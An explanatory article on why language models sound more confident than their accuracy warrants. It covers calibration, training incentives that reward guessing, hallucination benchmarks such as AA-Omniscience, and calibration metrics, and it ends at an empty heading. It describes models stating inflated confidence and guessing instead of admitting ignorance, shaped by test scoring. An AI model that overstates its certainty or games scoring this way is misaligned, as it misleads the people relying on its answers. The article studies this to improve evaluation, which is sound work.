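# The gap between persuasiveness and reliability in language models

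## What the gap is and why it can open

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers on almost any subject, and their wrong answers often read as well as their right ones. The gap between persuasiveness and reliability is the difference between how much a model's answers convince people and how much they should. This gap matters because, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an unreliable model does harm only to the extent that it persuades someone to adopt its conclusions or act on its advice.

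In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper he had written. Claude answered that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol, and what the participants' poems revealed about their understanding of environmental change. It does not deal with memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also had the wrong year. Illingworth (2026) recounts the exchange in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*.

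The answer was wrong, which is a matter of accuracy. It also sounded very sure, with the word "proved", an exact percentage and, Illingworth noticed, the confident tone of an abstract. This is stated confidence, which a model can express in numbers or just by its manner. How cautious the answer should have been is a third matter, and depends on what somebody means to do with it. A person reading for pleasure loses little by believing the 27%, but a head teacher about to rewrite a timetable because of it needed a warning to check the paper first. The fourth matter is how far the listener believed the answer. Illingworth did not believe it at all, but only because Illingworth had written the paper. With anyone else's paper, Illingworth admits, the summary alone would have given no clue that it was wrong.

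Caution is easy to confuse with low confidence. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 90% chance that a bad headache is only a migraine. If the other 10% includes bleeding around the brain, the right advice is still to go to hospital. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a study in which volunteers consulted a 2024 chatbot about written medical scenarios. Two volunteers described the symptoms of such a bleed in very similar messages. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

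### Sounding exactly as sure as one should

The word for a good match between confidence and accuracy is calibration, and the usual illustration is a weather forecaster. Take all the days on which she gave a 70% chance of rain. If it rained on about 70% of those days, and on about 20% of the days when she said 20%, and so on up and down the scale, she is well calibrated. (A later section gives the formulas.)

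A useful adviser needs discrimination as well as calibration. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination because her confidence does not separate the wet days from the dry ones.

### What training rewards

A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has written an answer. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust in two stages.

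In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the model's numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. A model's size is its number of parameters. Its scale also includes the amount of training text and the computation used in pretraining, and is usually measured by the computation alone. Pretraining does not reward truth as such. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. Imitation works very well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, and spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. It is less reliable for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people.

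OpenAI's post accompanies a mathematical paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which ties such errors to a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any model that generates text can also be used for this sorting, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. So if the sorting is hard, the model must also generate errors, and the paper proves that the rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes error-free training text, but real text contains errors.

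The same mathematics also explains why pretraining tends to make a model calibrated. If a model consistently gave too much probability to the statements it favours, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the bias. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart of how GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, answered multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Before post-training, the probabilities it gave its answers matched its accuracy well.

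But these probabilities are inside the program, and the person asking sees only sentences. Next-word prediction doesn't require a model to write "I'm fairly sure" when the probability is middling. A model that has learned how abstracts read will write something that reads like an abstract. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several models, reports that they got between 16% and 29% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. The confidence they stated was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above that. It was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their own probabilities on the same questions, so their stated confidence left out much of the doubt in those probabilities.

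The second stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers score the model's answers, automatically or with human ratings, and adjust it to favour the kinds that score well. They could use this stage to teach the model to express doubt when it is warranted, but the scoring often discourages this, for two reasons.

One reason the gap can open is that many tests reward guessing. If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever a wrong answer is marked no lower than a blank. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers want high scores on those tests, so they have an ongoing reason to prefer models that guess over models that admit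 ignorance.

The other is taste. Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. A good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding a short expression of doubt to otherwise unchanged answers. All five preferred wrong answers without the added doubt. Hedging a correct answer also made them worse at picking it over an incorrect one, by 22.6% on average. These were openly available reward models, the largest with about eight billion parameters, and the ones that large companies use in-house may be better. Still, several of the five were at or near the top of the public rankings.

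GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got visibly worse after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that works from scores. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), a co-author of the mathematical paper it covers, attributes this to scoring that treats "I don't know" as no better than an error. That may well be right, but raters' preference for confident answers would change the calibration curve in the same way, so the GPT-4 chart can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

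### Accurate but unconvincing, wrong but honest

Since different pressures act on accuracy, confidence, caution and belief, there is no reason for the four to move together, and they don't.

The medical experiment is an example of accuracy without persuasion. When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the three chatbots, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Volunteers who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Part of that drop has other causes, since many volunteers left out important symptoms and the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the actual conversations. Still, a large share of volunteers had a right answer on the screen, usually next to some wrong ones, and did not adopt it. Jones and colleagues print a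 similar conversation, in which a participant hears a correct explanation from a chatbot but sticks to the wrong answer.

A model can also be well calibrated even if it is often wrong. If it gets one question in five right and attaches about 20% confidence to each answer, it is a poor source of answers but doesn't mislead anyone. Calibration may even be easier for a weaker model. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how reliable its knowledge is.

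A model that explains its errors well is not necessarily good at avoiding them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could work out which piece of writing came from a seventeen-year-old. One model diagnosed its own errors at length and in detail, but it was the least accurate and the most confident of the six when it judged the texts blind. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. I would not rank models by this single, rather peculiar task, but it is enough to show that the two skills do not always go together.

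Persuasiveness can help people. Bean's volunteers would have been better off with a more persuasive chatbot, at least in the conversations where the chatbot was right. Persuasiveness becomes a problem when it no longer depends on whether there is good reason to be convinced.

### Three expectations

That leaves two things to find out. Does persuasiveness grow faster than reliability as models improve? And when it has, can listeners tell?

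One camp expects the gap to widen as models become more capable. It reasons that fluency depends on patterns and so keeps improving with scale, while rare facts follow no pattern and models learn them slowly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some errors will remain at any size, and that training on human preferences makes matters worse because raters like confident answers. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, arguing that a model has no access to the world its words refer to and cannot represent truth, so it cannot tell when it has made something up. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it "epistemia" when an observer can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge.

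The strong version of this seems overstated to me. Before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities tracked its accuracy, which is hard to explain if the model had no information about what is true. Gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable, but it doesn't have to fill them with confident errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never invents anything because it answers only a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

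Some researchers are more hopeful and expect the gap to close as models get better at recognising the limits of what they have learned. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews the rival explanations, cites 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and others in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, so a model can signal doubt sensibly without near-perfect knowledge. But a model may have a usable measure of its own uncertainty and, after the wrong post-training, still answer in the same confident tone regardless.

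The remaining view, which starts from that weak spot, is that the outcome depends mostly on how developers choose to train their models. Two small OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% wrong and declined only 1%, while OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrong and declined 52%. The two models differ in more than one way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a particular training method, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different rates of confident error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also cites a 2026 finding by Xie and others that the training objective affects whether a model's confidence is reliable more than prompting (the wording of the request) does.

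These expectations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns across models. If capability itself drives the gap, bigger models should have a larger gap than smaller ones with the same post-training. If the effect of self-knowledge is stronger, bigger models should have a smaller gap. If training choices matter most, the gap should differ more between two models of the same size with different post-training than between a small and a large model with the same post-training.

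Early evidence on whether people can tell reliable answers from merely persuasive ones is not encouraging. Penn State researchers found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if it passes on misinformation, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. When Jones and colleagues never told participants which answers were correct, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

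## Measuring accuracy and the willingness to say "I don't know"

To judge whether people trust a model too much, an evaluator has to know how often it is right, so an evaluation of the gap has to start with accuracy. It also has to count wrong answers separately from abstentions, the responses in which a model declines to answer or admits that it doesn't know. Otherwise it would miss that two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ almost threefold in wrong answers, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did.

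An evaluator collects questions with checkable answers, tells the model that it may decline to answer, sorts each response as correct, wrong, partly correct or abstained, and combines the counts with a formula fixed in advance. The choices made at each step can change the result substantially. A good example is AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched in November 2025 and revised as version 1.1 in October 2026. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax and case law to medicine and programming.

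### Choosing the questions

A usable question has exactly one right answer, short enough to compare with an answer key. Many natural questions don't meet these requirements. Jackson and colleagues had an automated system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, write questions from authoritative sources and then repair or discard the faulty ones. One draft question was which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Several do, so the system narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python programming language's documentation, because a correct answer would show knowledge of one web page, not of programming.

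The questions also have to be hard. When the best models get nearly everything right, a test no longer separates them and leaves few misses to study. Testers call such a test saturated. Jackson and colleagues tried out each question on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough, so a model with 68% accuracy on this set would do much better on the questions most people ask. Because no set stays hard for long, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed saturated questions and added new ones for version 1.1. It also revised questions that had turned out to be ambiguous or wrong.

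Keeping test questions secret matters for a similar reason. Once questions and answers are public, they can end up in a model's training text, on purpose or by accident, and the model may then repeat the published answers. Jackson and colleagues therefore published only 600 of their 6,000 questions, and version 1.1 no longer includes the published ones in its scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares the scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The correlation is 0.991, and the public scores are on average 0.2 points lower. If developers had widely trained on the public questions, those scores should have been higher. An average over 86 models could still hide one that was trained on the public questions, so an evaluator relying heavily on a single model's score should check that model separately.

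Whether to allow web search depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Artificial Analysis gives the models no search or other tools, so its test measures the facts stored in the model itself. Its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that stored knowledge matters even for a model that can search, because the model needs to know what to look for. For example, when a software question uses "MCP" to mean Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other programs, a model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that models still have an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. Search also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. Still, a product with search will probably make fewer factual errors than its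 model makes in this test, so anyone evaluating such a product should also run the questions with search on.

### Sorting the responses

Before each question, AA-Omniscience instructs the model to give just the answer or make clear that it doesn't know, and adds that not knowing is better than getting it wrong. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues count "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. If the model replies that it is not certain of the exact value without checking a source, they count the reply as an abstention.

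Other cases are less clear. Another question is who first proposed the thought experiment about fake barns in philosophy. The reply "I don't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet" counts as an abstention under the grading rules, although Ginet is the right answer and the reply would have been quite useful to a student. An answer that dates a feature to version 1.5 of a program counts as wrong if the key has 1.5.0. Evaluators have to write down such rules before seeing any results, because a lenient grader who marks borderline errors as partly correct will lower the hallucination rate of every model, and of some more than others.

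Because each model produces thousands of responses, a second language model usually grades them. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than the three alternatives they tried. Anyone who repeats this with other questions should also grade a sample by hand, since a model that grades dates and numbers well may be poor at grading legal holdings.

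### Turning the counts into scores

Artificial Analysis computes three figures from the same four counts:

- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)
- net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and adds nothing for an abstention or a partly correct answer. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0.

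Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the original version of the test and got 67.2% of all questions right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Per 100 questions, that is about 67 right answers, 24 wrong, 2 partly right and 7 abstentions, for a net score of 43. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which also gives a net score of 43. The newer model gave about two more right answers per 100 questions, but also about two more wrong ones.

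By about 1 November 2026, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Artificial Analysis gives two of the three figures for each model in its headline results, and the third can be calculated. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 22% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was therefore 69%, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered incorrectly (22 out of 32). Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy *c* satisfies *c* − 0.11(1 − *c*) = 0.54, which gives about 59%.

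| Version 1.1, about 1 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 22 | about 5 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones | about 76% | about 93% |

The bottom row, which is not one of Artificial Analysis's measures, probably matters most to somebody who has just received an answer. On questions this hard, about one in four of Fable 5.1's definite answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

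Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra's hallucination rate is 59%, and that of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is 55%. Since Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 66% accuracy, Astra's accuracy must be at least about that, so it gives no more than about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and has a net score of at least about 46. OpenAI's best model therefore still guesses on most of the questions it cannot answer correctly, though less than its recent predecessors did. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall in hallucination rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

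Scores from the two versions should not go into one trend line. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions are gone. (Fable 5.1 went up, from 43 to 46, perhaps because it had been losing points on questions with faulty keys.)

Small differences within a version also mean little. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that their scores hardly changed, but repeated runs don't show how much a score depends on which questions the testers picked. For a model with Fable 5.1's mix of answers, the 95% margin of error is about two points either way on 6,000 questions and about seven on the 600 public ones. Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, is therefore hard to distinguish from Fable 5.1. An evaluator who can only use the public questions shouldn't rank models five points apart or compare them topic by topic.

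### What a wrong answer should cost

Fable 5.1 wins on accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon on net score, so the ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Most tests have no such penalty, so they reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that have identical knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. B gets every point that A gets, plus a few for lucky guesses, so a developer who chooses by test results will pick B. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training with the same right-or-wrong grading often makes calibration worse.

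Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty looks odd but follows from the threshold. Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is

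*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling the *pt* terms leaves *p* > *t*.

With *t* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and with *t* = 0.9 it is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure of an answer can expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points by answering at *t* = 0.5 and 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 at *t* = 0.75. At *t* = 0.9 it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should say that it doesn't know.

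AA-Omniscience's net score is the case *t* = 0.5. Applying the other penalties to the same November answers gives very different results:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 17 |

The two models score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is about half a point. Jackson and colleagues suggest that penalty as a possible future change, so a reasonable revision of the formula would erase Gemini 4 Carbon's lead. If the penalty is three points or more, their scores are far apart.

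The lower rows are a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned the nine-point penalty, or even the one-point penalty. A model told only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer could sensibly abstain below 50% confidence, or below 90%, and its score partly depends on which threshold its developer happened to train into it. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. Otherwise, every model has to trade errors against missed answers, and no single model is best unless it is always right. Once the threshold *t* is stated, the best policy is to answer when *p* is above *t* and otherwise abstain, whatever the value of *t*. They call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds, as a later section on stakes describes.

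India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream tests that developers compete on, including programming tests, to do the same. They doubt that another specialised hallucination test will change much while the mainstream tests still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by giving AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, but 10 of those percentage points are for accuracy and only 5 are for not hallucinating.

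### Where the hallucination rate misleads

Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in a September 2026 snapshot of the original test. Going by its name, the model has only about a billion parameters, and it can't have known many of the answers to questions written for experts. A rate of 1% means that it declined to answer, or gave a partly correct answer, on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. That is honest of its makers, and useful if the model's job is to pass hard questions on to something else, but a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have an even lower rate, 0%.

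The net score has a milder form of the same weakness. A model that always abstains scores 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero. The leading models now score far enough above zero that always abstaining would no longer put a model near the top.

Even in less extreme cases, a lower hallucination rate doesn't always mean more reliable answers. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and about 49% incorrectly. Haiku spared its users many wrong answers by declining to answer more often, but when it did give a definite answer, it was no more reliable than GPT-5, as both were right a little over 40% of the time.

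The hallucination rate can also get worse as models improve. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model of November 2025 by net score, was wrong on about 31 questions in 100, and its hallucination rate was a little under 50%. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 was wrong on only 24 in 100 on the original version of the test, but its rate was 73%. It answered so many more questions correctly that its errors made up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Anyone who quotes a hallucination rate should therefore quote accuracy too.

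Hallucination rates also depend on whose definition is used. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the company first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model that month. Different denominators explain only part of the gap, because Astra's net score implies that it answered at least 19% of all AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly. The figures must come from quite different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

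A score may reflect more than one model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable, another Claude model answers it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that this happened with 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5. The combined score is the right measure for customers, who get the same substitution, but a researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 itself has learned needs the results from the other 91%.

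The hardest limitation to fix is that people rarely ask for a single date or number. They ask for a biography, a memo or an explanation of a diagnosis, which may contain dozens of factual claims. A model that is unsure about one claim can't just decline the whole task. It has to leave out the doubtful detail or flag it, which a test with one-line answers doesn't allow. Even if each claim is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it would be natural to grade such answers by how many errors they contain, in which case accuracy means the share of claims that are true. That alone would favour short, vague answers, so the evaluator also has to check for missing facts. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it left out key facts more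 often, which AA-Omniscience can't detect.

Some newer tests do grade long work for invented facts. Artificial Analysis runs one with the legal AI company Harvey. It sets 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and checks each finished document against the source files. A document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The rule is severe, but a lawyer who has to sign the document would probably choose it too.

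## Measuring the confidence a model states

A lawyer who can't check every citation in a long memo needs to know which ones to check first. A model's stated confidence can help only if it is lower for the citations the model is more likely to have gotten wrong. To test this, an evaluator records the model's stated confidence in each answer, marks the answer right or wrong, and checks whether the lower-confidence answers are wrong more often.

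Developers rarely publish this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of tests in every report but no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI did publish a calibration chart for GPT-4, but later reports dropped the practice. Reviving it would take little work, because most tests already mark each answer right or wrong, and developers would only need to add a confidence figure for each.

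### Where to find a model's confidence

A model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability is about 0.65. Length alone lowers this product, so evaluators often take its *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. In this example, the result is about 0.87.

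Token probabilities exist for every answer, even when no one asks the model about its confidence. But they measure how likely the model was to use those particular words, not how likely the answer is to be true. For example, "Lyon" and "the city of Lyon" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. This problem is smallest in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. A common variant, called P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence.

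An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, which works for any task and any chatbot. A bad result is ambiguous, because the model may have no useful information about its own reliability, or it may have some and fail to express it in the number. Many models also tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

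The chat window doesn't show token probabilities, and few people ask for a percentage, so most listeners judge a model's confidence by its wording, such as "I believe", "probably", or a flat assertion with no hedge. This is also the hardest signal to measure. Models hedge sparingly, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, so there may be little to count. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) adds that methods for detecting hedges depend heavily on the subject area, and that existing work does not separate hesitancy put on for show from real doubt. If a model opens every answer with "I may be wrong, but", the phrase doesn't help listeners tell which answers to doubt.

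The signals can differ widely. In the audit described earlier, models stated far more confidence than their own probabilities implied. Evaluators therefore have to report which signal they used, and a test of what a product's users experience has to include the confidence expressed in the prose.

### Three scores for ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states its confidence each time:

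| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin, *N* is the total number of answers, *a* is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and *c* is their average stated confidence. The three bins contribute 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.11 and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the ECE is 0.18, which means the stated confidence is off by 18 percentage points on average.

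The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* in each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A right answer given at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.9² = 0.81. The penalties for all ten answers add up to 2.44, so the score, which is the average penalty, is 0.244. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

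**AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*p* right > *p* wrong) + ½ × P(*p* right = *p* wrong)

Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs and the same confidence in 7. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) ÷ 24 = 0.69. A perfect ranking would give 1, and a random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

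A second model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its calibration is perfect. All 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are tied on confidence, so it has no discrimination.

| | Varied confidence | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.244 | 0.240 |
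| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The second model scores better on two of the three measures, but its confidence is useless to the lawyer because it is the same for every answer and so doesn't show which ones to check first. The first model overstates its confidence but ranks most of its right answers at the top. Whether calibration or AUROC is more useful depends on the application. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged. But anyone with enough past answers can correct a model that regularly states 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while no correction can make a constant confidence show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

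The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which is why the two models have such similar scores. It also depends on how hard the test is. A model that always states its true accuracy *a* as its confidence gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%. A score of 0.10 is therefore very good for a model with 60% accuracy, but slightly worse than this baseline for one with 90%. Evaluators should report the baseline next to the score.

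ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten of the first model's answers into one bin would lower its ECE from 0.18 to 0.14, because the underconfidence at 40% would cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Bins with few answers can make ECE too high. Five answers given with 90% confidence can be 80% or 100% right but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error in that bin.

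A method can do well on all three scores even if its confidence has little to do with the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A method that based its confidence only on each question's difficulty, ignoring the answers, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

Real models seem to do something similar. Xia and colleagues had 11 models, mostly from 2024, answer the same questions several times and state their confidence. When a model gave two answers with different meanings, its confidence in them differed by only about 6 points more than its confidence in two wordings of the same answer. A small difference would be reasonable if both answers were wrong, but the difference was hardly larger when one was right and the other wrong (9 points) than when both were right or both wrong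 (8 points). P(True) did much better, with differences of 35 and 23 points respectively.

### One model, three levels of overconfidence

The newest measurements of stated confidence vary widely, even for closely related versions of one model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence in almost all its answers between 90 and 100 out of 100, with an average of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that when the model had to tell AI-made portraits from real ones, its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

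In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its chance of success at 62% on average, but settled about 10% of them. That is an impressive result for open problems, but the estimates were very poor forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.351, while an estimate of 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

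Some of that gap comes from letting the model choose the conjectures. A model that picks the problems it is most confident of solving will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated, so the gap would probably be smaller on conjectures chosen by somebody else. The model also made these predictions before starting work, which is harder than judging a finished answer. Even so, the three results together make it hard to summarize GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration in a single figure. A calibration figure describes a model on a particular kind of question, so an evaluator should measure it on the questions the model will get.

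Models also score differently on the same questions. On the private multiple-choice test described in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time. Two models beat the human tester, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

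### Turning words into numbers

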